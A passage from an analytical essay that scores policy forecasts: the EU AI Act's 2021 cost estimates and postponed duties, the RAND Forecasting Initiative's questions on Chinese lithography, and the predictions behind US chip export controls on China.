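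The 2021 cost tables have no entry for general-purpose models. This was probably the assessment's most important miss, but a register would not have recorded it, because a score covers only the questions that someone thought to ask and the Commission made no testable prediction about these models. Harrington and colleagues found agencies that had miscounted the workers or factories affected by a rule, whereas the final AI Act covered a whole type of product that the Commission's estimate had left out.

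General-purpose models also make the forecasts that the Commission did make less reliable. A company may now be able to build a tool for screening applicants by writing instructions for an existing model, for much less than €170,000. If such a tool costs €20,000 to develop, compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 adds 30 to 35% to the cost, rather than 4 or 5%. General-purpose models also make it unclear how to count AI applications, and without a count nobody can calculate the high-risk share.

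### Late standards and postponed duties

In its assessment, the Commission expected companies to rely on harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at its request. A company that follows the relevant standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without a standard, the company has to work out for itself what a phrase such as "appropriate accuracy" requires.

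The law entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In its 2025 proposal to amend the law, the European Commission reported that the standards were missing and that countries had been slow to appoint the necessary authorities and certification bodies. It warned that these delays could significantly increase compliance costs. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives a similar reason for postponing the duties, namely that companies should have the standards and guidelines before they have to comply.

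The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, less than a week before the old deadline. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, a delay of a year.

In 2021 the Commission predicted costs "by 2025", but because of the delay, companies had no high-risk duties in 2025. If the Commission meant that companies would spend €100 million to €500 million that year, its forecast was almost certainly too high, and the think tank's 2021 forecast of €10 billion was much further off. If the forecasts were conditional on the duties being in force, neither can be scored. The conditional reading is fairer, since both sides were arguing about what the duties would cost, not when they would start.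 But neither side stated the condition, so each could now choose whichever reading suits it.

The table applies the same test to the assessment's main predictions, as of December 2026.

| Prediction in the 2021 assessment | Can anyone score it now? |
|---|---|
| Compliance will cost €6,000–7,000 per high-risk system | No, but a survey of companies could test it after December 2027 |
| No more than 5–15% of AI applications will be high-risk | No, because nobody has an agreed count of all AI applications |
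| AI investment in the EU will be €30–65 billion in 2025 | Yes, once the scorer chooses a source |
| Companies will be able to rely on harmonised standards | Yes. The standards were not ready for the original deadline |
| Each country will need 1 to 25 staff to supervise the law | Not fully until every country has appointed its authorities |
| The law will increase trust, and so the use of AI | Only in part. Surveys can measure trust and use but not what they would have been without the law |
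| Without an EU law, national laws would have cost companies as much or more | No, because this is a counterfactual claim |

The cost forecast is still useful despite the postponement. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they mainly gave the EU more time. If that is right, companies will eventually face much the same duties whose costs the Commission estimated in 2021, and a survey in 2028 or 2029 would be a reasonable test of the forecast. But the amendments simplified some requirements, so a scorer would have to check that the survey and the original estimate covered the same work.

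The US record gives a starting probability of about 30% that a survey will find an average cost between roughly €4,900 and €8,100 per system. In the budget office's sample, 12 of the 40 cost estimates that researchers had checked were within 25% of the later figure. This is only a rough guide, because the American rules dealt with things like cotton dust and air conditioners. The late standards and the omitted quality management systems suggest a higher cost than the Commission predicted. The contractors' method suggests a lower one, because it assumes that companies start from nothing on every duty. Language models may also lower the cost by drafting much of the documentation, a sort of technical change that earlier estimates missed.

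It is not clear who would carry out the survey. The Commission's provisional monitoring plan lists indicators such as serious incidents, AI investment, the share of companies using AI and public trust in AI. Each has a named source, which most policy documents lack. But the plan gives only the desired direction of change for each indicator, with no target or deadline. It also omits the two most disputed figures, the cost per system and the share of systems classed as high-risk. The Commission promised an evaluation five years after the rules became applicable. If that period starts in December 2027, the evaluation would be due at the end of 2032, more than 11 years after the forecasts.

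### Are chip export rules exempt?

US chip export rules can skip an important part of this assessment process, but they are not fully exempt from it. Most US impact assessments are based on Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. The order exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, but that exemption doesn't cover rules on exporting non-defence goods, such as commercial AI chips.

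Congress gave export controls a separate exemption, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, from the usual procedure in which an agency publishes a draft rule, collects comments and answers them before the rule takes effect. The Commerce Department can still ask for comments, and it has done so for some chip rules after they were already in force. The exemption lets the department act before foreign buyers can stockpile chips, but companies and researchers may have no chance to challenge its estimates beforehand.

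A full assessment of chip controls might still leave out the most important prediction, which is how much a shortage of chips would slow Chinese AI developers. Agencies are used to estimating what companies will spend to comply, and they could add the sales that American firms would lose. But they could describe the expected benefit in words, without predicting how long the delay would be or when it should be visible.

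## Foretell, INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative: a public record of technology-policy forecasts

When an agency describes the benefit of a policy only in words, people outside the agency can still write the forecast questions it left out. One public platform began doing this for technology policy in 2020, and later included several questions about Chinese chipmaking. Three institutions ran the platform in turn before it closed.

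Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) launched the platform as Foretell. In 2022 it became INFER, under a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security research, with seed funding from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. INFER's founders hoped to add classified sites for government later, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024). RAND took over in February 2024 and relaunched the platform under its own name that September. The software company Cultivate Labs operated it throughout.

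By the end, 3,433 people had made 200,901 forecasts, according to the archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The platform had published 409 questions and scored 298 of them. Nearly 300 scored questions are enough to distinguish skill from luck, but only among forecasters who answered most of them. The average participant made 59 forecasts, including updates.

### From scenarios to metrics

A forecast question has to be narrow enough to settle, while policymakers tend to ask about something as broad as the future of US-China relations. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, tried to connect the two. They began with three scenarios for 2025:

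- **Tense Economic-Security Balance:** US-China tensions rise and the AI industry booms, but the industry and the Pentagon are deeply divided.
- **Virtually Integrated:** tensions ease and the industry booms, with much of its work done remotely across borders.
- **Domestic & Securitized:** tensions rise, the economy weakens, and AI companies rely more on defence money.

They left out a fourth combination, in which tensions ease and the industry declines, because they and the experts they consulted thought it unlikely.

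Each scenario has predictors, which are trends that should appear in the years before it. Nobody can observe a predictor such as "rising tensions" directly, so the authors chose metrics to stand in for it and asked the crowd to forecast those. They then compared each forecast with a projection from past data:

T = (F − P) / W

Here F is the crowd's forecast, P is the projection, and W is the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, the range of values expected from past data. The result, T, is the "trend departure".

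In 2020 the crowd forecast that US-China trade in goods would total $505 billion in 2021. The projection was $647 billion and the interval was $156 billion wide, so the trend departure was −142/156, or −0.9. Dividing by the interval shows how surprising a gap is. Trade in 2019 fell short of its projection by only $109 billion, but trade had been steadier before then, so the interval was only $71 billion wide and the departure was larger, at −1.5.

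Page and colleagues treated falling trade as a sign of rising tensions, so it counted as +0.9. The other three metrics were visas for Chinese nationals (1.1), Americans' unfavourable views of China (0.5) and Chinese military flights near Japan (0). The four metrics average 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and the flights a tenth would raise the average to 0.8, so the index depends partly on a judgment about which metrics matter.

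### Scoring the 2025 scenarios

The paper concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely, and found mild evidence for Tense Economic-Security Balance over the other. It assigned no probability to either, so the forecast has no Brier score.

The forecast did well when judged more loosely. By 2025 the AI industry was booming, and successive restrictions had cut China off from many advanced chipmaking machines, as AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* recounts. Tense Economic-Security Balance comes closest to this outcome. But the forecast has no threshold for "deep divisions" between the Pentagon and the AI industry, so supporters and critics could each find examples that support their view.

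CSET later published results for many of the metrics, which allows a stricter check of the reasoning. The table averages those results for each predictor. Some results cover an earlier period than the forecasts in the brief, and there was no result for the flights near Japan.

| Predictor | Forecast departure | Actual departure | Scenarios that a rise supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China tensions | 0.6 | 0.9 | Tense Balance, Domestic |
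| Pentagon investment in AI research | 0.2 | 0.05 | Tense Balance, Domestic |
| Commercial investment in AI research | 0.2 | −0.2 | Tense Balance, Virtually Integrated |
| Migration of skilled workers | −0.3 | No result | Virtually Integrated |
| Remote work in technology | 5.2 | 1.6 | Virtually Integrated |

The crowd was right about tensions, but the commercial metrics that should have given early notice of an AI boom came in slightly below trend. These metrics were big technology companies' revenue, private technology fundraising, and job advertisements that mentioned machine learning, all rough substitutes for AI research spending. The questions looked only months ahead, and ChatGPT was released too late to affect them. As a result, the early indicators for the scenario that came closest to what happened gave little sign of it.

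CSET published its data and model, so someone could extend the 2020 projections to 2025 and compare them with later trade and visa figures. But confidence intervals usually widen as a projection extends further ahead, so even a large change over five years might produce a small trend departure.

### The first 16 results

CSET tested the method on the 16 metric questions that had settled by then. For trade in 2020, the crowd forecast $510 billion and the projection was $635 billion. The actual figure was $560 billion. The crowd's error was 0.3 times the confidence interval, and the projection's was 0.5 times.

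Across all 16 metrics, the crowd's average error was 0.28 and the projection's was 0.54. The crowd was closer on nine, the projection on two, and CSET called the other five ties because the errors differed by less than 0.1.

About 70% of the crowd's advantage came from three metrics that moved sharply: remote jobs for software engineers, visas for Chinese nationals, and news articles on privacy and security. On remote jobs, the projection missed by 1.6 and the crowd by 0.1. Forecasters in 2020 knew that offices had closed, but the projection used only earlier data. Without that metric, the average error would be about 0.29 for the crowd and 0.47 for the projection. The crowd would still be more accurate, but its lead might have been smaller in an ordinary year.

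The crowd also missed declines in funding for facial recognition companies and in critical coverage of the technology, both of which it had expected to follow past trends. CSET warned that the sample was small, and that some questions had stayed open during the period being forecast, when forecasters could have looked up part of the answer. For the questions where this seemed most likely to matter, it checked earlier forecasts and found no material difference.

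### Questions from a disagreement about the Pentagon

Besides using scenarios, forecasters can choose questions by finding out where experts disagree. CSET tried this with the question of how relations between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley would develop. Its researchers interviewed and surveyed 17 people with a stake in the matter and split them into those who expected relations to improve over five years and those who expected them to stay the same or get worse. Both groups and a crowd of nearly 400 people then forecast metrics that might explain the disagreement.

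The groups' forecasts differed significantly on three metrics. The optimists expected higher revenue for big technology companies and more valuable Pentagon contracts for them, while the pessimists expected more Americans to have low confidence in the military. The crowd sided with the pessimists on all three.

CSET compares the crowd to a reliable third party that could arbitrate such disputes. How well that works depends on the crowd's record on similar questions, which is short at 16 settled metrics. Still, both sides can check the forecasts later. Disagreements about causes are harder to resolve this way. Nearly half the optimists, but none of the pessimists, thought a stronger technology sector would improve relations. Even if both sides forecast the same revenue for technology companies, they would draw different conclusions about relations.

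### Two questions about Chinese lithography

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The Dutch firm ASML dominates the market for immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and is the only commercial maker of the more precise extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. The United States and its allies restrict sales of this equipment to limit China's supply of advanced chips.

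In 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a Chinese organisation would produce its own machines for high-volume manufacturing:

- DUV machines that process at least 140 wafers an hour, before 1 January 2026
- EUV machines that process at least 90 wafers an hour, before 1 January 2030

Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND, helped develop the questions and planned to compare the crowd's answers with those of RAND analysts. The platform said it would not score either question "due to stakeholder interest in a longer time horizon". This reason makes sense for the 2030 deadline but less for the 2026 one, which was only 13 months after forecasting closed. The platform had waited that long before, when it stopped taking forecasts on China's share of chip-equipment makers' 2021 revenue in April 2021 and settled the question in May 2022 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *What percentage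 of the combined revenue of the top five semiconductor manufacturing*, 2020).

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In 2022, will the Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment Co. list a new* (2022), an earlier question, was much easier to settle. It was about whether China's leading lithography firm, known as SMEE, would add a machine to the products on its website that year, and the platform settled it ten days after the year ended. But a company can list a machine that no chip factory wants. The 2024 questions were closer to what policymakers needed to know, although settling them required information from inside Chinese factories.

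### Six experts and 80 forecasters

RAND published the comparison in May 2026 as *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap*. The details below come from *兰德想预测中国光刻机的未来，但它问错了问题* ("RAND wants to predict the future of China's lithography machines, but it asked the wrong question"), a critical 2026 article by the Chinese news site Guancha on the web portal NetEase (网易).

RAND put the questions to two groups in autumn 2024. The first was six experts in subjects including AI governance, China policy and chip supply chains. They spent a day using the Delphi method, which RAND invented in the 1950s, making anonymous forecasts in three rounds with an open discussion after the first round. The second group was 80 forecasters from the platform, about half of them certified for high accuracy, who had five weeks to submit and revise their answers.

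| | DUV by 2026 | EUV by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Six experts | 25% | 10% |
| 80 forecasters | 37% | 45% |

RAND judged the experts more accurate than the crowd on DUV by 12 percentage points, the gap between the crowd's 37% and the experts' 25% when the answer is "no". The experts had mainly cited the lack of time, which many in the crowd argued political will and money would overcome.

The better answer is "no", though it depends somewhat on the wording. Guancha's article on 网易 reports that SMEE's newest DUV machine was being tested at the chipmaker SMIC, and that some sources put its speed near 200 wafers an hour. If that is true, someone could argue that China had produced a machine "capable" of high-volume manufacturing. The AI Futures Project is much more sceptical, writing that the machine appears to exist mostly in statements and rumours. It gives more weight to a prototype from a newer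 firm, Yuliangsheng, which SMIC was reportedly testing in September 2025, with mass production planned for 2027 at the earliest. Neither account describes a machine that had proved itself in regular production.

One "no" is very weak evidence that the experts were better forecasters. Their Brier score on the question is 0.06 and the crowd's is 0.14. But the experts gave "no" a 75% chance and the crowd gave it 63%, so the outcome is only about 1.2 times as likely if the experts' probability was right as it is if the crowd's was.

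Even the gap between the experts and the crowd depends on which crowd figure one uses. In early November 2024, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed a consensus of 25% for DUV, the same as the experts' final figure, and 32% for EUV. Guancha reports that people who first forecast in the last week pushed the probabilities up. The platform had promised not to score these questions, so guessing could not lower these late forecasters' scores. The study may also have combined the forecasts differently from the platform.

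Guancha's article also criticises the expert panel. One expert began at 75% on the EUV question, but by the third round all six were between 10% and 15%. The other five may have persuaded the outlier with good arguments, or the outlier may have given in to the group.

### What a "yes" in 2030 would mean

The EUV question will be a better test of the two groups. The crowd's probability of a "yes" is 4.5 times the experts', and the experts' probability of a "no" is about 1.6 times the crowd's.

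So far the evidence favours the experts. In August, James (2026) reported in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that China's EUV prototype had made no chips, and put Chinese output of lithography machines at five a year, compared with ASML's 130. China has also missed earlier targets. Its 2015 industrial roadmap called for domestic production of immersion DUV machines before 2025, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls on the U.S. and Chinese*.

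The AI Futures Project estimated how long China would need to develop EUV lithography at ASML's pace. The industry took 23 years to go from the first commercial EUV research consortium in 1997 to making 5-nanometre chips with EUV machines in 2020. Counting 23 years from 2015 or 2021, two possible starting dates for China's effort, gives 2038 or 2044. Treating China's 2025 prototype as equivalent to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008 gives 2037 to 2039.

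These dates are for large-scale commercial use, which is a harder test than RAND's. ASML began shipping its first high-volume EUV machine in 2017, three years before the 5-nanometre chips, so the comparable range for RAND's question would be roughly 2034 to 2041, still well after the deadline. But the estimate is based on a single company's history, and China has advantages that ASML lacked. It knows which designs worked, it has hired former ASML employees, and it can use AI in the research.

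Other forecasts on the subject are harder to settle because of their wording. The analyst Dylan Patel predicted in March 2026 that China would have "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030, but the AI Futures Project notes that this term could describe ASML's machines at any time from 2006 to 2019. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about a "fully functional" machine, and a single prototype might meet that description. RAND's figure of 90 wafers an hour is clearer than either, although it sets no minimum for the number of machines or their reliability.

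Guancha mainly objects that RAND asked about the wrong thing. China already owns hundreds of ASML's DUV machines and can use them to make advanced chips by printing a pattern in several passes. A correct forecast about Chinese-made machines is therefore little help in predicting how many chips China will produce in the next few years. The question matters more for later growth, because without its own machines China can expand its most advanced production only by importing equipment whose export the Dutch government controls.

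A "yes" would also be ambiguous evidence about the export controls. Chinese chipmakers have avoided domestic lithography machines because ASML's are better, and the controls give them a reason to buy and improve the local ones. A working Chinese EUV machine in 2030 could mean that the controls failed to stop its development, or that they helped fund it by increasing sales of Chinese machines.

### The closure and the archive

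*RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) reports that the platform attracted 32,565 forecasts from people in 66 countries in 2024. RAND's researchers used it for work on lithography, Russian disinformation and African security, and a US government client asked for forecasts on security hotspots. On 22 May 2025, RAND still said the initiative aimed to become the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025).

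The initiative closed some time after that. A notice on its archive gives no date or reason, only that the initiative "has concluded". Neither this closure nor the end of the US intelligence market shows how accurate their forecasts were.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative has kept the forecasters' rankings and the 298 scored questions, with their outcomes and the crowd's changing probabilities. The rankings cover each of seven seasons and all time, and are based on relative Brier scores, which compare forecasters with one another. Anyone can use the question data to check how well calibrated the crowd was and how much its forecasts improved as deadlines approached. The rankings alone couldn't show either, because the best forecaster would rank first even if the whole crowd forecast poorly.

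The remaining 111 questions, including both on lithography, are not part of the scored record. Like SciCast, the platform closed before a deadline had passed. Someone else will have to decide in 2030 whether China has built an EUV machine that meets RAND's definition, and compare the answer with the 10% and 45% probabilities that the two groups gave in 2024.

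## US chip export controls and the claim that computing power limits Chinese AI

RAND's questions about lithography machines cover a small part of the argument for US export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, because officials believe that a shortage of computing power ("compute") will hold Chinese AI back. That belief depends on a chain of predictions, and there are now four years of evidence relevant to them.

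### The predictions in the official texts

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, gave the original reasons for the chip controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. BIS intended to limit China's ability to buy such chips, manufacture them, and "further develop AI" for these purposes.

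A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tied the controls more closely to the largest models. BIS had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits were almost as good for training AI as the restricted ones, so it restricted those too. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes large clusters of advanced chips as "necessary to train" the most advanced models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, the month most of it was due to apply.

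BIS explained its reasons at length but did not quantify the delay it expected. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, stated a goal of "as large a lead as possible" but made no prediction. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) collects bolder press commentary that described Huawei as "crippled" or "kneecapped" by earlier US sanctions. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) recounts that in September 2023 Huawei announced a phone with an advanced processor made in China.

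Congress requires BIS to report every year on how its controls affect American technological leadership, as a commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out. That requirement doesn't oblige BIS to check whether Chinese AI has slowed down.

CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* says the controls aim to cut China off from high-end chips, the tools for making them, and the Western components it would need to build its own tools. The controls can hold back Chinese AI only if four predictions come true. The table turns each prediction into a question that someone could have asked in October 2022, with invented thresholds.

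| Prediction | Forecast question | Source that settles it | Answer the rationale needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI needs ever more compute | By the end of 2025, will any model come within 10% of the best one's benchmark scores with less than a tenth of its training compute? | Epoch AI's database and the AI Index | No |
| China cannot replace the denied chips | Will Chinese-made chips supply more than 25% of the AI computing power that Chinese firms add in 2025? | A BIS estimate | No |
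| Leaks stay small | By the end of 2025, will Chinese firms have obtained more than 500,000 restricted chips without a licence? | US court and enforcement records | No |
| Chinese models fall behind | At the end of 2025, will the best Chinese model trail the best American one by more than 10%? | The AI Index | Yes |

Chris Miller, who wrote the semiconductor book *Chip War*, gave an early assessment of the controls in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, July 2025). He judged that the controls had greatly slowed Chinese chipmaking but had done little to slow the improvement of Chinese models. He thought the controls might have made the models harder to run for large numbers of users, and that they had kept Chinese firms from building much AI infrastructure abroad.

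### Compute and the supposed plateau

The officials who designed the 2022 controls were watching "scaling laws", the observed tendency of AI models to improve as training runs get larger. But the rationale for the controls also requires that developers with much less compute be unable to match the leaders, who use enormous amounts.

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released models that almost matched the best American ones and had cost a fraction as much. By September 2026 Chinese developers were still closing the gap with less compute, according to *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026). This suggests that the answer to the first question is yes, which would count against the rationale for the controls. But the question can't be settled cleanly, because the leading American developers mostly don't disclose how much compute they use for training.

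US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, which could explain some of their efficiency, though Osmonbekov reports that analysts don't consider it the only explanation. If the accusation is right, part of the computing behind the Chinese models was done in American data centres. Following the leader would then take far less compute than leading, which would still require a lot, and the controls could keep China in second place without opening a wide gap.

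Another objection is that compute matters less because AI progress has slowed. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (February 2026) argued that strict controls made sense if superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at all cognitive tasks) was close and needed the best chips, because delaying China by a few years might then give the United States a permanent lead. But the paper said that AI progress had "plateaued" and that scaling seemed "to have hit a wall", in which case the controls mostly cost American firms sales.

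Later data contradict the plateau. The evaluator METR measures how long a task can be, in skilled human working time, for a model to complete it in half of attempts. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reported in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. At that rate, it would grow more than fivefold in the nine months after Brookings published its article. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, also reached a record high in November, above its earlier trend.

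So the premise was wrong about AI progress in general. These measures can't test the narrower claim that scaling had hit a wall, because they don't distinguish gains due to larger training runs from gains due to better methods. They also don't show that superintelligence is close. But Brookings's case for looser controls depended on slow progress, and by its own reasoning, fast progress strengthens the case for strict ones.

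The February article also gave no measure or date. In June, Brookings was still citing an analyst who called the improvements between model generations marginal. A forecast that METR's doubling time would exceed a year by November 2026 would have proved wrong, with no need to argue about what "plateau" means.

### Replacing the missing chips

BIS wrote in 2023 that it had aimed the controls at "key gateway items" that Chinese firms needed and China didn't make. That describes the situation when the controls began, and the rationale depends on it staying roughly true. Two commenters doubted that it would. One passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American firms. The other expected China to be able to make advanced chips at "significant cost and on a slower timeline".

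The second comment has held up well. *Where Are They Now*, from the newsletter Eye on China, reports that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025. According to Brookings, the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-5 in early 2026, a model with strong coding abilities that relied entirely on domestic chips.

Yet American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites AI Index figures in which three American companies accounted for 96% of the world's AI compute capacity in late 2025, while Huawei had a small but growing share. Both figures can be right. The 96% figure appears to count chips by supplier, so an Nvidia chip in a Beijing data centre counts as American. A country can also become more self-sufficient by importing less. Suppose Chinese factories make 100,000 chips and Chinese firms import 900,000. The domestic share is then 10%. If the controls cut imports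 to 144,000 and Chinese output stays the same, the share rises to 41%.

The 41% share suggests that the answer to the second question is "yes", although a share measured by number of chips or by value could be much higher than one measured by computing power. The rationale for the controls has held up better in absolute terms. Miller called China a marginal producer and contrasted a US estimate of Huawei's 2025 output, which the next section examines, with the roughly one million weakened Nvidia chips that China legally imported in 2024. The controls didn't stop China from replacing foreign chips, but they seem to have kept its total supply small.

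### Smuggling, shell companies and rented chips

The prediction that leaks would stay small has been the least accurate. Until 2024, a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips. That is four times the threshold in the third question and about twice China's legal imports of Nvidia's weakened chips in 2024. Miller also says the United States enforced its controls much less effectively than most observers had expected.

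Sanders, an expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, argues that the controls impose "a large differential cost" on Chinese AI even with the current smuggling, and that Washington could make smuggling negligible if it had the political will. Feith, who also favours the controls, complains that policy and enforcement have drifted. These complaints may be fair, but they also let supporters blame almost any failed forecast on weak enforcement. A forecaster should say in advance whether a prediction concerns the controls as written or as enforced. Officials choosing a policy in 2022 needed predictions about the controls as they would be enforced.

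Chinese firms can also rent restricted chips without importing them by using data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. A commenter warned BIS about this after the 2022 rule, and BIS replied in 2023 that it was concerned too. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that its licence requirement covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). That November, three years after acknowledging the problem, BIS adopted a rule on remote access to stop companies from circumventing the restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

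Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the new rule, suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered firms with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. That equals about 570 of the most powerful chips that Chinese firms can now apply to import. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except those for some American-owned customers.

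The wording of the question determines whether the renting before November counted as a leak. Lawyers dispute how far the earlier rules covered renting, so a question about "chips obtained without a licence" might exclude all of it.

The new rule makes a better forecast possible. In June, Brookings judged the reported evasion too small to show that Chinese firms depended much on American chips. If so, closing the route should make little difference to Chinese models in 2027. People who think Chinese AI has depended on rented chips should expect a visible slowdown. Both sides could write down now how much they expect the gap between the two countries' models to change by the end of 2027.

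### How far behind are Chinese models?

The last prediction is the one that matters most to policymakers, and its result depends heavily on how they measure the gap.

Chinese models are close behind US models in average benchmark performance and catching up. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model works through programming tasks largely by itself. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper and may have used a different measure, so the two figures don't necessarily show a trend.

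With a threshold of 10%, the rationale probably passes narrowly at the end of 2025 and clearly fails six months later. One month's model releases cut Bloomberg's gap by a third, so the result on any single date depends partly on release schedules. An average over a year would be more informative.

The percentage gap between two models also shrinks as their scores rise, even if the gap in points stays the same. If an American model scores 40 and a Chinese one 35, the Chinese model is 12.5% behind. If they later score 90 and 85, it is less than 6% behind, but it makes 50% more errors than the American model (15 for every 10).

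Chinese models look further behind when the gap is measured in time. Brookings put them several months behind in June 2026. How much that lag matters depends on how fast the leading models are improving. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months applied to both countries, a Chinese model seven months behind would handle tasks only about a quarter as long as the best US model could. The same lag would have mattered much less if AI progress had plateaued. Public rankings exclude models that companies have built but not released, so they may misstate the gap between the best systems in each country.

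"Fall behind" can mean either staying behind or slipping further back. Chinese models have stayed behind on most measures. If a shortage of chips were hurting them more each year, we would expect them to have slipped further back, but the benchmarks show no sign of that. In July 2025, Miller saw a possibility that larger American chip clusters would widen the gap within a year or two, but he thought recent trends pointed the other way. Bloomberg's measure supports the view he leaned towards.

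### Running models and selling infrastructure

A developer needs chips to train a model and more chips to answer users' requests. The controls may therefore have limited how widely Chinese firms could deploy their models, even if they had little effect on the models' quality.

Miller found some signs that computing power was limiting Chinese AI. DeepSeek restricted access to its service in early 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand, and an executive at the cloud company Tencent suggested that shortages could slow AI adoption. But media reports indicated that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be sitting unused. Miller tentatively attributed this to state-owned companies buying chips for political reasons and then managing them badly. If so, China could have idle chips and a shortage at the same time, because the firms with the best models didn't own the idle ones.

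Later evidence doesn't resolve the matter. Chinese models cost about a sixth as much to use as leading American ones, according to estimates that Brookings cites. Such low prices are hard to reconcile with a severe chip shortage, though efficient models or a willingness to lose money could explain them. Forecasting how much text Chinese firms' models process in a given month would be useful because that measures deployment directly, but somebody would have to get comparable figures from the companies.

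The record on infrastructure abroad is clearer. In mid-2025 Miller could find only one announced foreign deployment of Huawei's AI chips, a plan for 3,000 in Malaysia that the Malaysian government later retracted. The AI Index figures for late 2025 also suggest that Chinese suppliers had a very small share of the world market. A supporter of the controls who had predicted this in 2022 would deserve credit.

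The journalist Timothy B. Lee warned that the AI Diffusion Rule's quotas and paperwork would eventually push middle-tier countries towards Chinese chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule, so nobody can score that warning.

### What the opponents predicted

Some of the opponents' predictions are too easy to satisfy. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls "alone will not prevent China from further developing advanced AI". Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) argues that they can't stop frontier AI from spreading. Both are very probably right, but Chatham House itself describes the policy's aim as slowing China down and giving the United States more time, which the controls could do even if both predictions came true.

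Two other predictions are more informative: that the controls would cost American firms the Chinese market, and that they would speed up Chinese self-sufficiency.

The first claim should be that American firms would not recover the market after Washington relaxed its ban on chip sales, since the ban itself obviously reduces sales. Brookings made this claim in June 2026, writing that US firms had "exactly zero market share" and no prospect of regaining their old dominance. Eye on China put Nvidia's share at just under 60%. The two figures probably cover different periods, or one counts new purchases and the other counts chips already in use.

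Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports. In 2024 Nvidia earned $12 to $15 billion in China, or $3 to $3.75 billion a quarter, from the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with the controls. The new sales were 64 to 80% of that quarterly rate, so a forecast of zero sales would have been badly wrong. But in November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips and had no plans to resume, so the prediction that American firms wouldn't regain their dominance still looks sound.

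It's less clear that the controls caused this. Brookings argues that Beijing stopped trusting American suppliers after Washington repeatedly changed the rules. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, replies that China's drive for self-reliance is older than the controls. Brookings' own example supports FDD. In the early 2000s, China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic payments market so that a Chinese network could develop, a decision unrelated to American export controls.

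The prediction about self-sufficiency has the same difficulty. The domestically made share of China's chips rose, as the opponents expected, but they claim it rose faster than it would have without the controls. The two halves of the policy probably had opposite effects. Blocking Nvidia's chips gave Chinese buyers a reason to choose domestic ones, while blocking chipmaking equipment made domestic chips harder to produce. The ban on chips could therefore have sped up self-sufficiency even if the policy as a whole did not.

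### The H200 and its conditions

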